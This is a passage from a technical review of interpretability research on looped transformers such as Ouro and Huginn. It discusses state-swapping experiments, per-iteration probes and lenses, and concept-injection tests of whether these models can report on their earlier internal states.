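A frontier that advances step by step doesn't prove that each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model solves one move per iteration, and an experimenter replaces the arrangement it has just computed after move 8 with a different one. If the model computes the answer to move 9 from that arrangement, all later answers should be wrong. If it computes every answer from the list of moves alone, only the answer to move 8 can change.

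Zhang and colleagues ran this test on two models. After one iteration, they replaced the state at one position with a resampled state that didn't belong to the input, let the remaining iterations run and recorded which answers changed. Positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, and the error spread only to later positions that it hadn't reached. The boundary between the two groups moved at each model's own speed v. So each iteration continues from the previous one's result.

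The absence of damage at earlier positions is weaker evidence than the moving boundary. These models have no position encodings, so they presumably learn the order of the moves from causal attention, which would prevent a changed state from affecting earlier positions anyway. But causal attention alone wouldn't make the boundary move.

Whether the replaced result stayed wrong depended on the model. In two S₄ models and one S₅ model, 95 to 99 percent of the replaced results stayed wrong to the end if the frontier had already passed them. An A₅ model corrected all but 2 percent. The researchers also copied a run of solved positions from one input into another after 16 iterations. An S₄ model kept nearly all the copied answers, while the A₅ model changed 99 percent of the positions back to the right answers for the second input.

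Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the test in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. Their models simulate a machine that has a few internal states and a table of which input moves it to which state. The prompt contains the table and 32 inputs, and the models solve one input per iteration. The researchers took two prompts that described the same machine but led to different states at input 8. After iteration 8, they copied the vector at position 8 from one run into the other.

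The researchers could simulate the machine, so they knew which answers the model should give if it used the copied vector. In 237 pairs of prompts, the correct answers for the copied state differed from those for the original, and in all 237 the model gave the copied state's answers for the next 24 inputs. The result was the same in each of ten models. Worse performance alone could mean only that the copying had disrupted the model, but 24 correct answers in a row are hard to explain unless the vector holds the machine's state and later iterations use it.

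*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that follow arrows between 16 nodes. Most of the models took about one step per iteration when they had enough iterations, and several when they didn't. When the researchers copied in the state from a prompt with the same arrows but a different starting node, the model finished the other prompt's walk. In two of three models, this worked every time after the second iteration.

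When the other prompt had different arrows, though, the model should have continued from the copied node along the arrows in its own prompt. This happened above chance in only one of five models. In the other four, the state may contain more than the current node, such as later steps of the walk that the model has already computed.

Models also don't always advance the same distance in each iteration. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a model on walks of eight steps and found that it mostly advanced one node per iteration on some walks and two on others. They then froze the block and trained a small linear map that altered the state before the next iteration. One version of the map made the block take one step in 99.6 percent of cases, and another made it take two in 98.2 percent. The incoming state evidently determines which computation the same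 weights perform.

### When the loop runs past the answer

A finished answer can disappear again if the loop continues. For inputs of 32 moves, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies per position:

| Model | 8 iterations | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, trained with about 8 iterations | 69% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| A₅, retrained for about 8 iterations | 61% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 13% |
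| Z₆₀, trained with about 8 iterations | 75% | 74% | 45% | 12% | 5% |

The S₄ model had too few iterations in training to finish 32 moves. Given twice as many, it solved the late positions it had missed, but with further iterations its answers got worse. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports a similar decline in a sudoku solver.

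Zhou and colleagues show that the training target affects how much accuracy a model loses when it runs for more iterations than in training. When they graded only the answer to the last input, their models were 100 percent right after 32 iterations, the number used in training, but 61 percent right after 33 and 22 percent right after 64. When they graded one randomly chosen position in each example, the models were still 99.8 percent right after 64 iterations. This target required early positions to hold their answers until the end, because any position could be graded.

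Even a model that keeps its answers may not have them in usable form right away. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state as soon as its answer could be decoded, and accuracy fell to 4.1 percent in the models that kept 99.8 percent of their answers. Freezing each position four iterations later did no harm. The later steps apparently needed something from the state that wasn't ready when the answer could first be decoded.

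### Combining facts stored in the weights

In all of these tasks, either the prompt contains the rules or the model needs only one small table of combinations. Language models also have to combine facts they learned in training, as in the question about Picasso's birthplace. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a four-layer block run R times. Each question was a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse", with one token for each entity or relation.

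The first experiment had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts. The models trained on all the single facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions, but 5 percent of the facts never appeared in the two-hop questions. The test questions each combined two of those facts. With R = 1, an ordinary four-layer transformer, the model failed completely, and so did an eight-layer transformer. With R = 2 the model learned to answer the test questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with R = 4 after about 2,000.

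The models first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer new questions built from familiar combinations of facts, and only much later learned to answer questions built from facts they had never combined. In the R = 4 model, the last stage came after roughly a hundred times as many passes as memorization. The ordinary eight-layer model found the bridge entity for such questions only at layer 7 or later, too late to look up the second fact, while the looped model could look up that fact in the next iteration.

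Kohli and colleagues tested whether the final answer depended on the bridge. They corrupted the part of the input that determines the first hop, then restored the original state at the position where the bridge emerges. Restoring it at any layer of the first iteration helped recover the final answer.

A second experiment used chains of up to dozens of hops over 200 entities and 10 relations, adding longer chains once a model had mastered shorter ones. A model trained with six iterations learned chains of up to 13 hops and could handle 17 with more iterations at test time. A model trained with eight learned up to 16 hops and could handle 24 with more iterations. Models trained with four iterations or fewer gained nothing from extra iterations. The first few hops took by far the longest to learn. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then very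 few more to reach 19.

Here too, extra iterations eventually did harm. The model's margin for the right answer over the next best rose to a peak and then fell, on both short and long chains. Input recall didn't prevent this, although Bansal and colleagues had used it for that purpose. Training with a random number of iterations slowed the decline.

On an earlier version of the dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but they had learned a shortcut. Kohli and colleagues replaced states in a 60-hop question one by one and found that only the last few relations affected the answer. Those relations nearly determined the final entity by themselves, so the models had learned to skip the rest of the chain. The researchers rebuilt the data so that every relation maps the 200 entities one to one, and the last few relations alone no longer help predict the answer.

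### The result without its history

In these experiments, later iterations use what earlier ones computed, which is the second sense of access. But the tests show only that the models use the latest intermediate result. A model could do this without representing that it had computed anything, just as someone can continue a sum from a subtotal on a slip of paper without knowing who wrote it.

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) edited the state of Kohli and colleagues' six-iteration model as it answered ten-hop questions. At a single token, they replaced the part of the state that encoded the current entity with the corresponding part from another question. When this introduced a different entity, the later entities and the final answer changed accordingly. When the entity was the same but the other question had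 reached it through different relations, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5 percent of cases.

If one chain reaches Eve through Ben's boss and another through Max's cousin, the model continues from Eve in the same way. This is correct for the task because the remaining hops depend only on Eve. The part of the state that drives the computation therefore need not record the route, though other parts might. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, a probe could still decode a node about two iterations after the walk had passed it, even though the model's output layer already ignored that node.

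### From small models to language models

These results may not transfer to Huginn or Ouro. Those models have billions of parameters and learned from ordinary text, where few sentences require a long chain of steps that each have one correct result. Zhang and colleagues say their claims don't cover either model, partly because tokenization makes it unclear what counts as one position in text. Kohli and colleagues also don't claim that their results carry over fully to language models.

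Sesodia and colleagues discuss why Lu and colleagues found little sign of a chain of steps in Huginn. Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's states directly into words, but this method revealed every step in only a few of Sesodia and colleagues' models. Training Huginn with a random number of iterations and truncated gradients may also have discouraged such chains. The random number of iterations can't be the whole reason, since Kohli and colleagues' model learned chains of 22 hops with a randomly varied number of iterations.

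There is some direct evidence from Ouro that the state an iteration receives can steer what a language model looks up next, at least after training on the task. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Ouro 2.6B on sentences in which people pass a letter along up to four times, then trained a linear map to adjust the state between iterations. On questions with eight transfers, the model got 251 of 256 right with the map and none without it. When the researchers let the map affect only where 16 attention heads in the fourth iteration looked, the model still got 248 right.

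*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies Ouro without such training. It uses questions like "What color is in Bob's box?", where the model has to find the box before the color, and focuses on those that Ouro gets wrong after iteration 1 and right after iteration 3. It traces how later iterations redirect the search by holding parts of the attention mechanism at their values from iteration 1. These questions take two steps and all their facts appear in the prompt, so they are much less demanding than the 24-step continuations in Zhou and colleagues' small models.

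## What probes read at each iteration

A language model trained on ordinary text has no list of correct intermediate steps, so researchers can't score its iterations as they score a shuffled deck. They can instead train probes on its states to see what becomes readable at each iteration. Two studies of Ouro seem to conflict. In one, good and bad answers become easier to tell apart over the iterations, and in the other they become harder to tell apart.

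### Predicting success from 48 tokens

Jan Kirin's preprint *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (version 4) tests whether a looped model's states can be used to predict early on if its answer will be right. The model is Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro 2.6B that other researchers trained further with reinforcement learning. Kirin kept its weights frozen and gave it synthetic logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists a few facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

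In earlier versions of the preprint, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. An audit then found that in 56 percent of the usable answers to one set of puzzles, the model had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may only have been checking an answer already in the text. In the new test, the probe reads the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and the test excludes answers that state a conclusion within those tokens.

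Kirin measures success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

But a probe could do well just by recognizing hard puzzles. On the same answers, prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof were alone enough to score 0.686. Kirin therefore tested a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, with the analysis fixed in advance. Token confidence and simple facts about the puzzle together scored 0.681, the states scored 0.683, and all of them combined scored 0.734. The gain of about 0.05 from adding the states was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

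Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle removes the effect of puzzle difficulty. In the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. Much of this accuracy seems to come from the timing of the conclusions. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76 percent of pairs where the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, and in 52 percent of the rest. The probe may have picked up signs that the model was about to commit early, since early answers were often wrong.

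The text also contains this signal. A classifier that used only its word and character patterns scored 75 percent on the same 73 pairs. The within-question score was 53 percent on GSM8K and 57 percent on the version of Ouro before reinforcement learning, both too close to chance to be conclusive. Because the probe combines states from all four iterations, its score doesn't show which of them carries the signal.

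### Ranking answers at each iteration

To look at iterations separately, Kirin used a task with far more data, in which a probe ranks finished candidate answers to a question by quality. The candidates came from public datasets, and many of the wrong ones were deliberate corruptions of right ones. For candidates A and B with states h_A and h_B, the probe computes

s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

where w is a learned vector. Swapping the candidates flips the sign, so the probe can't favor whichever comes first. The table gives the share of questions on which the probe's top choice was among the best candidates. Chance is 0.28.

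| Model and layer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, layer 8 of 48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Ouro 2.6B, layer 8 of 48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Ouro 1.4B, layer 4 of 24 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Huginn, end of the block | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

By iteration 3, layer 8 of Ouro-RLTT was as informative as the last layers in iteration 4. Huginn's score rose more slowly, to 0.44 at iteration 8, but each of its iterations has only four layers. The scores in the first column are less convincing because probes trained on shuffled labels, which should score at chance, scored 0.35 at layer 8 in iteration 1 and 0.42 in iteration 4. Kirin hasn't found out why. The real probe's advantage over these controls grew from 0.06 to 0.19.

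Kirin also applied probes trained on one iteration to another without retraining them. Probes from iteration 1 lost 0.11 to 0.21 at iteration 4, while those from iterations 2 and 3 lost nothing measurable. In the other direction, at layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on iteration 4 read iteration 1 about as well as a probe trained there, and at layer 8 it lost only 0.045. This second result mostly rules out the conclusion in version 3 of the preprint that iteration 1 stores the information in a different form, which would give a later reader a clue to the iteration number.

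The simplest explanation is that the direction stays much the same across iterations but the signal is weak at first, so a probe trained on iteration 1 estimates the direction badly. Huginn's probes from iteration 1 seemed to transfer well to iteration 4, but they fell 0.093 behind by iteration 8, where the signal was stronger. Probes also transfer well among Ouro's later iterations, so this signal does little to distinguish those iterations.

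The same kind of probe also works on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary transformer without looping, though with lower accuracy (0.54, compared with 0.63 for Ouro-RLTT on the same questions).

### Attempts to steer with the signal

Kirin tested whether pushing the states along a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones produces more right answers. It chose such directions in seven ways, including the probe's own weights and three small trained components, and none changed the success rate consistently. The most ambitious method earned more reward during training. On 12 new tasks it scored 0.479, against 0.458 for a random direction and 0.438 without steering.

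Other uses failed too. Kirin perturbed copies of the computation and let them continue, which found a correct answer in 61 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the same number of ordinary samples. Giving extra iterations to questions a probe marked as hard worked no better than assigning them at random. Light fine-tuning, meant to tie a direction to correct answers, brought no measurable benefit from the direction and lowered the model's plain accuracy by 9.4 points.

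A probe did help an outside observer decide which finished answers to trust. Kirin used a probe on the text before the final-answer line to score answers and accepted the top 70 percent. Of those, 92.6 percent were correct, compared with 88.4 percent when surface features such as length and confidence were used instead.

The steering failures are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. The steering changes were tiny, several tests used only 6 to 12 tasks, and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that read the first 48 tokens. A probe's direction can also correlate with success without causing it. Kirin calls the signal "proto" introspection because "nothing here shows that the model itself uses it".

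### Asking the model and probing it

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, compared what a linear probe can extract from a model with the model's own response when prompted. They ran the 1.4B and 2.6B versions of Ouro and their reasoning variants for one to eight iterations, and trained the probe on the layer at 80 percent depth. The models had to judge whether an answer was safe, using the BeaverTails dataset, or whether a solution to a math problem was correct, using DeepMath.

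With more iterations, the verbal verdicts became more accurate overall while the probe slowly became less accurate, and both changes narrowed the gap between them. In an invented example, if the verdicts improve from 60 to 72 percent and the probe falls from 85 to 80, the gap shrinks by 17 points, from 25 to 8, and 5 of those points come from the probe's decline. Someone who looked only at the gap might conclude that looping had taught the model to express what its states contain.

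The paper calls the verbal test self-verification, but Ouro was checking math solutions written by a different model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers chose problems that Qwen3-235B got right 40 to 60 percent of the time. Spotting errors in these solutions tests reading comprehension and mathematics, and a model could do it without any access to how it had computed an earlier answer. Kirin's ranking task has the same limitation, but the 48-token test uses answers that the probed model wrote itself.

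Chen and colleagues also argue that the best possible probe can't do worse than the best verbal verdict, because the model computes its verdict from its final state and a probe could copy that computation. This is right for an ideal probe that can read any layer. A linear probe on one layer may do worse, and its decline shows only that the information became harder for a linear map to extract there. The researchers present the work as preliminary and limited to one kind of looped model. In a second experiment, they injected concepts into the states, and the models recognized the concepts mainly when the injection came in the last iteration.

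### Why one probe improves and the other declines

The choice of layer is the most promising explanation for the clash. In Kirin's first iteration, accuracy barely changed between layer 8 (0.40), layer 16 (0.43) and layer 24 (0.42), but at layer 8 of the second iteration it was 0.56. So accuracy rose somewhere between layer 24 of iteration 1 and layer 8 of iteration 2, a range Kirin did not probe. If Chen and colleagues counted depth within one iteration, which the paper doesn't specify, their probe was at about layer 38 of 48, inside that range. It may have picked up the signal in iteration 1, leaving little room for accuracy to improve in later iterations.

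This would explain why their probe didn't improve, but not why it got worse. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the decline. Kirin's probe compares two answers to the same question by subtraction, which removes much of what they share. Chen and colleagues' probe classifies each answer by itself, after training on 16,000 examples. The words in an answer may often be enough to tell whether it is safe, and early states should represent those words well. Ouro's training rewards every iteration for predicting the next token, so later states may lose some information about the text as a whole.

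Ouro was trained with four iterations, so half of Chen and colleagues' range also lies outside its training. After the fourth iteration, Ouro's states don't settle and its scores slip. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro 1.4B's MMLU score fell from 67.45 percent with four iterations to 64.49 percent with eight. But they also found that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses as they raised the number of iterations to eight, and the verbal verdicts in Chen and colleagues' test improved over that range too. Chen and colleagues describe a slow decline with increasing iterations and mention no break after the fourth, so running past the trained number of iterations probably isn't the whole cause.

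Neither study ran a direct test, which would mean training both kinds of probe on the same answers, at layers 8 and 38, and comparing iterations 1 to 4 with 5 to 8.

### Looking for a chain of thought in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate steps that lead to Huginn's answers. They gave the model arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and instructed it to answer without written reasoning. If Huginn worked through these steps internally, the intermediate result should become readable first and the final result some iterations later.

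The logit lens converts one of Huginn's intermediate states directly into word probabilities, as if it were the last state. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers. The results depended on both the lens and the layer. After the last layer of the looped block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher who used only one lens on one layer could have concluded that Huginn wasn't processing numbers at all.

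In their main test, Lu and colleagues used 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the best layer for each lens. Both results rose quickly in the model's ranking of possible next tokens during the early iterations, without the expected delay between the two, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places around iteration 6. Huginn might be re-evaluating the answer using the intermediate result, but the researchers did not test this.

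Benchmark scores also showed no sign of a hidden chain of thought. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.11 percent of GSM8K problems with 4 iterations and 4.93 percent with 32. With written reasoning, it solved 24.87 or 38.13 percent, depending on the scoring rule.

The null result has limits. Huginn got only 19 percent of the sums right, so some of the 67 successes may have been lucky guesses. The lenses read only the last token, but the model could compute the intermediate result at an earlier one. Two small steps may also fit into a single iteration. Lu and colleagues say their results don't rule out a hidden chain of thought and suggest intervening on the states next.

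Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a decoder that takes the remaining layers into account. It estimates how a small change in a state would change a later state, averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier)

Multiplying a state by J approximates its contribution to the later state, and the model's output layer can then convert the result into words. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens produced "boots" and "footwear" from Ouro's first iteration and "Italy" from the second, although the prompt never mentions Italy. Lu and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of ordering, but this is a hand-picked example from a different model. On a simpler question about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" already ranked first at the end of the first iteration.

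### Do Ouro's answers change between iterations?

Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, also tested whether later iterations revise an answer or merely repeat it. They used Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and many cases are ambiguous. They trained probes on Ouro 1.4B to predict the answer each iteration would give. Within an iteration, the probes became accurate after a few layers, but their accuracy fell again at the start of the next. The state at the end of one iteration did not reliably predict the answer of the next.

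The answers often changed in the early iterations. Out of 1,000 pairs, iterations 2 and 3 gave the same answer on 551, and iterations 2 and 4 on 361. From iteration 4 on, neighboring iterations almost always agreed. Ouro's states keep drifting during these iterations, so a stable answer doesn't imply a stable state. Zhu and colleagues call this process faithful because the answer depends on the successive states and is not fixed from the start.

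The figure of 361 doesn't fit that interpretation well. With only two possible answers, two independent coin flips would agree about 500 times, whereas the two iterations gave opposite answers most of the time. A likely reason is that the overall preference shifted between them. For example, if iteration 2 answers "true" in 80 percent of cases and iteration 4 in 20 percent, regardless of the question, they agree on 320 pairs in 1,000. Answers can change this way without any reconsideration of the two questions.

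The top prediction also changes much less often on ordinary text. Wang and Reid found that Ouro 2.6B's top prediction after iteration 3 matched its final prediction for 92 percent of tokens.

Zhu and colleagues used these indirect measures because they believed they couldn't manipulate the hidden reasoning, but Wang and Reid did. When they removed the direction for a single relevant concept from the states in iteration 2, Ouro still gave all 42 answers it had given correctly before. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, it gave only 6 of them. Removing ten directions for random words left 87 to 97 percent of answers intact across their models. So later iterations depend on what iteration 2 passes on, but they can restore one missing concept. Unlike probing, this experiment changes the states, so it provides evidence that the model uses them.

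### Readable at every iteration, but not remembered

In Huginn, a result can stay readable for many iterations even if the loop hasn't stored it. With the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" from iteration 2 or 3 onward in every part of the 16-iteration run that their lenses covered. Huginn may have stored this early result, but with input recall it could also have computed "Tokyo" anew at each iteration.

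To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced the recalled input with that of a prompt that differed in one word. They did this partway through the run and did not alter the state. In all 30 tests, Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations. When they removed the recalled input at iteration 8, the answer's median rank among possible next tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 in one iteration and then to chance.

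The block never ran without the input during training, so the collapse alone could be a malfunction. The swap is harder to dismiss that way, because the model then answered a normal question correctly. Finding Tokyo with a probe at iteration 10 therefore doesn't show that Huginn carried it over from iteration 3.

Wang and Reid's lens detects only content that affects the next token, so it would miss an early result that was stored in the state but not used. The swaps show that Huginn does not keep its old answer, but they don't show whether fainter traces of earlier iterations survive.

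### When a probe succeeds or fails

A probe can improve over the iterations because the information it reads becomes easier for a simple classifier to extract, even if the states contain no new information. Ouro has no input recall, so the states of iteration 4 for a whole text are a function of those of iteration 1, and by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the answer. The text itself already determines whether a candidate answer is right. The same reasoning applies to Zhu and colleagues' failed prediction, since the states at the end of one iteration fully determine the next iteration's answer, even if a linear probe on them can't predict it.

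The preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that an ordinary probe can miss information that a model's state contains. Merin made ten copies of a math question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then used a probe to identify that digit from Ouro 1.4B's state at the last prompt token. A probe trained in the usual way on different questions was right 15 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When Merin subtracted the average state of the ten copies, which removes everything they share, the same kind of probe was right 92 to 97 percent of the time.

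The digit was in the state all along, but its effect was small compared with everything else that varies between questions. Lu and colleagues' failure to find a chain of steps is therefore weak evidence that Huginn has none. Subtracting the average requires all ten copies, so this method can't decode a single new prompt.

A probe can succeed at finding a value even if the model hasn't computed it. From the state at the last prompt token, Merin could also read a color word mentioned in an irrelevant sentence, with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. If the state carries a trace of every input, a probe that seems to find the sum of two numbers may be computing the sum itself from their traces.

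Even when a model has computed a result, it may not use it at the position where a probe reads it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, for the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a probe could read the country at the last token of the prompt with 92 to 100 percent accuracy. But replacing the whole state at that position with one from another question did not change the answer to the other country's capital. The model used the information about the country at the city's name, earlier in the prompt.

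In the same preprint, Merin looked for an intermediate sum that Ouro 1.4B never wrote down. He found a faint trace that changed with whether the problem called for adding or subtracting, as a computed result should. The trace explained less than 1 percent of the variation left after removing copies of the inputs. Merin then swapped this component between pairs of problems. The answer changed to match in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent when the swapped component was random. Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses the trace.

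## Concept injection: can a looped model report on an earlier iteration?

Concept injection tests whether a looped model can report on its own states, which probes and swapped states can't show. It adds to the states a concept that the prompt never mentions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used it on nine Claude models. Chen and colleagues then applied the method to Ouro, in the main injection test of a looped model so far.

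### How Lindsey planted a concept

To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average over prompts about other words:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about [another word]")

Next came a new conversation. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, does so on half of the trials, and wants to know whether the model detects one and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the software changes the state at the same layer:

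h ← h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection and then named the right concept. The order matters because the vector could push a model to write "bread", and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial with a late injection, Claude Opus 4.1 denied that anything was there, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then changed its answer.

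Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable strength and a layer about two thirds of the way up. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Even when random vectors were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, they led the model to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

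Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can access its earlier states. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the states of the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. Adding the vector after the forced word had no such effect. The answer therefore depended on states at earlier tokens, which a feedforward model can read from the key-value cache.

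### The test on Ouro

Chen and colleagues took vectors for 50 concepts from the layer at 80 percent depth, using the average of 100 other concepts as the baseline. They extracted vectors at each of iterations 1 to 8, ran Ouro for one to eight iterations, and injected the vectors at every iteration of each run while asking the model about injected thoughts. They ran 64 trials per concept and used Qwen3-235B to judge whether each reply claimed an injection and whether it named the right concept. The detection score was the rate at which Ouro claimed an injection when there was one, minus the rate when there was none.

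The researchers had hoped that extra iterations would act as a kind of continuous introspection. An early injection leaves many more layers to process the injected concept, so if looping helped the model inspect its states, early injections should be the easiest to report. *Detecting the Disturbance* had found roughly this pattern in an ordinary transformer.

Ouro showed the opposite. It detected injections more often overall as the number of iterations increased, but was more likely to detect those closer to the final iteration. It named the concept better only when the injection was in the final iteration.

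The block receives no iteration number, so it runs the final iteration like any other. With separate caches, a run that stops at iteration 4 and one that continues to iteration 8 compute the same states up to iteration 4, at least until the first word of the reply. If an injection at iteration 4 works in the first run and fails in the second, the four additional iterations must have caused the failure by affecting the planted concept.

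Chen and colleagues conclude that Ouro doesn't continuously attend to its own representations and that its processing of them is limited to the last iteration, but their results don't fully support this. If the injection is also at 80 percent depth, ten of the 48 layers in Ouro 2.6B remain after it in the final iteration. Those layers would read the vector from the residual stream as the upper layers of an ordinary transformer do, and nothing would return to layer 1, so the successes with final-iteration injections wouldn't involve the loop. Only the weak result for earlier injections bears on access to an earlier iteration, and it has several other possible explanations.

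### A push toward the word

Injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection. The effect is almost direct when the vector is injected close to the output, because the output layer scores each word by its match with the final state. A model asked what its injected thought is about may therefore begin the usual reply and complete it with "bread" because that word now scores highest.

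This alone could make the final iteration look special, because softmax turns an added score into multiplied odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bread" normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming next, that an injection in the last iteration raises its score by 8, and that each further iteration between the injection and the output halves that increase.

| Injection in a four-iteration run | Added score at the output | Chance of "bread" |
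|---|---|---|
| Iteration 4 | 8 | 23% |
| Iteration 3 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Iteration 2 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Iteration 1 | 1 | 0.03% |

One iteration after injection, half of the planted signal remains in the state, but the model almost never names the concept. A sharp drop in naming therefore doesn't imply that the state has lost most of the signal.

Feedforward models show a similar split between naming and detecting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both in Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. Detection peaked for injections in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, they started the reply with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. Naming improved steadily as the injection moved toward the late layers. Lindsey also found that injections in the latest layers sometimes made Claude mention the concept without reporting an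 injection.

The push explains the naming result in Ouro well but the detection result less well, because nothing in a bread vector obviously favors the word "yes". But an injection can bias a model toward "yes" on this kind of question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked an injected Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection. At many injection layers, Qwen said yes about as often as when asked about itself. At one setting, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they selected for further tests, the question about its own state still drew more yes answers than these questions did. Chen and colleagues' correction subtracts false alarms in runs without an injection, so it can't remove a bias that the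 injection creates.

### Fading in a loop that doesn't settle

If a looped model's update were a contraction, meaning that it always brought different states closer together, repeated iterations would gradually erase a concept injected at iteration 2. Ouro's update is not a contraction, and over long runs its nearby states move apart. This does not settle whether an injected concept can still fade.

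A looped model can report on an earlier iteration, since its long-run behavior is a poor guide to what happens over four iterations. In the noise tests on Ouro, small disturbances shrank during iterations 1 to 4, but larger ones did not. Chen and colleagues don't give the strength of their injections, so it is unclear whether those would shrink.

A disturbance can also keep its full size but no longer affect the output. For example, a block might turn any difference (a, b) between two runs into (−b, a), while the output depends only on the first number. Adding (1, 0) at the end of the last iteration then changes the output by 1. If it is added one iteration earlier, the difference arrives as (0, 1), which is just as large but doesn't change the output. Later layers could recover it only if they had learned to use the second number.

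Training may also have taught Ouro to overwrite what an earlier iteration leaves behind, because training rewards every iteration for predicting the next word, and an irrelevant concept like bread doesn't help with that. Wang and Reid found that Ouro's later iterations could make up for a single concept removed from iteration 2, so the block may also correct for an added one. This inference is a guess, because removing a relevant concept and adding an irrelevant one are different interventions.

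So fading could still explain the result even if the states don't converge, though perhaps only the part of the signal that the output can read fades. A probe for the planted concept, trained on the states of the last iteration, would have helped to distinguish this from the whole signal fading. Without that measurement, the model's failure to report the concept from iteration 2 could mean that the concept was gone, that it was there but no layer read it, or that some layer read it and the model still answered no.

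### Other weak points of the Ouro test

A vector from iteration 1 may mean something else at iteration 4. Chen and colleagues' design partly deals with this by also pairing every injection with a vector from the same iteration. They report that naming improved only for final injections and don't list these matched pairs as an exception, so a mismatch in meaning can't fully explain the result. The effective dose could still differ between iterations. If the states grow or shrink from one iteration to the next, the same vector will disturb some of them more than others.

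In most of the test, Ouro also ran for more iterations than it did in training. Runs of one to eight iterations, with a single injection at any iteration, give 36 combinations, and 26 of them come from runs of more than four iterations. Of the ten at lengths Ouro was trained on, four have the injection in the final iteration, so only six test whether it can report on an earlier one.

The replies are also hard to grade, because a language model has to judge whether each one claims an injection, and strong injections produce garbled or obsessive text. Lederman and Mahowald found their own automated grader too lenient about concept names and, in one experiment, searched the replies for the concept word instead. Lindsey excluded the amphitheater case by requiring a reply to claim an injection before naming the concept. Chen and colleagues don't mention such a rule.

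Ouro may also be a poor candidate for any test of self-report. Its largest version has 2.6 billion parameters, and the standard versions have only been pretrained. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in 42 percent of trials without one and about 40 percent of trials with one, so it could not tell them apart. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared only after preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. If Ouro can hardly detect an injection anywhere, testing it can't reveal much about where detection is hardest.

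### What feedforward models manage without a loop

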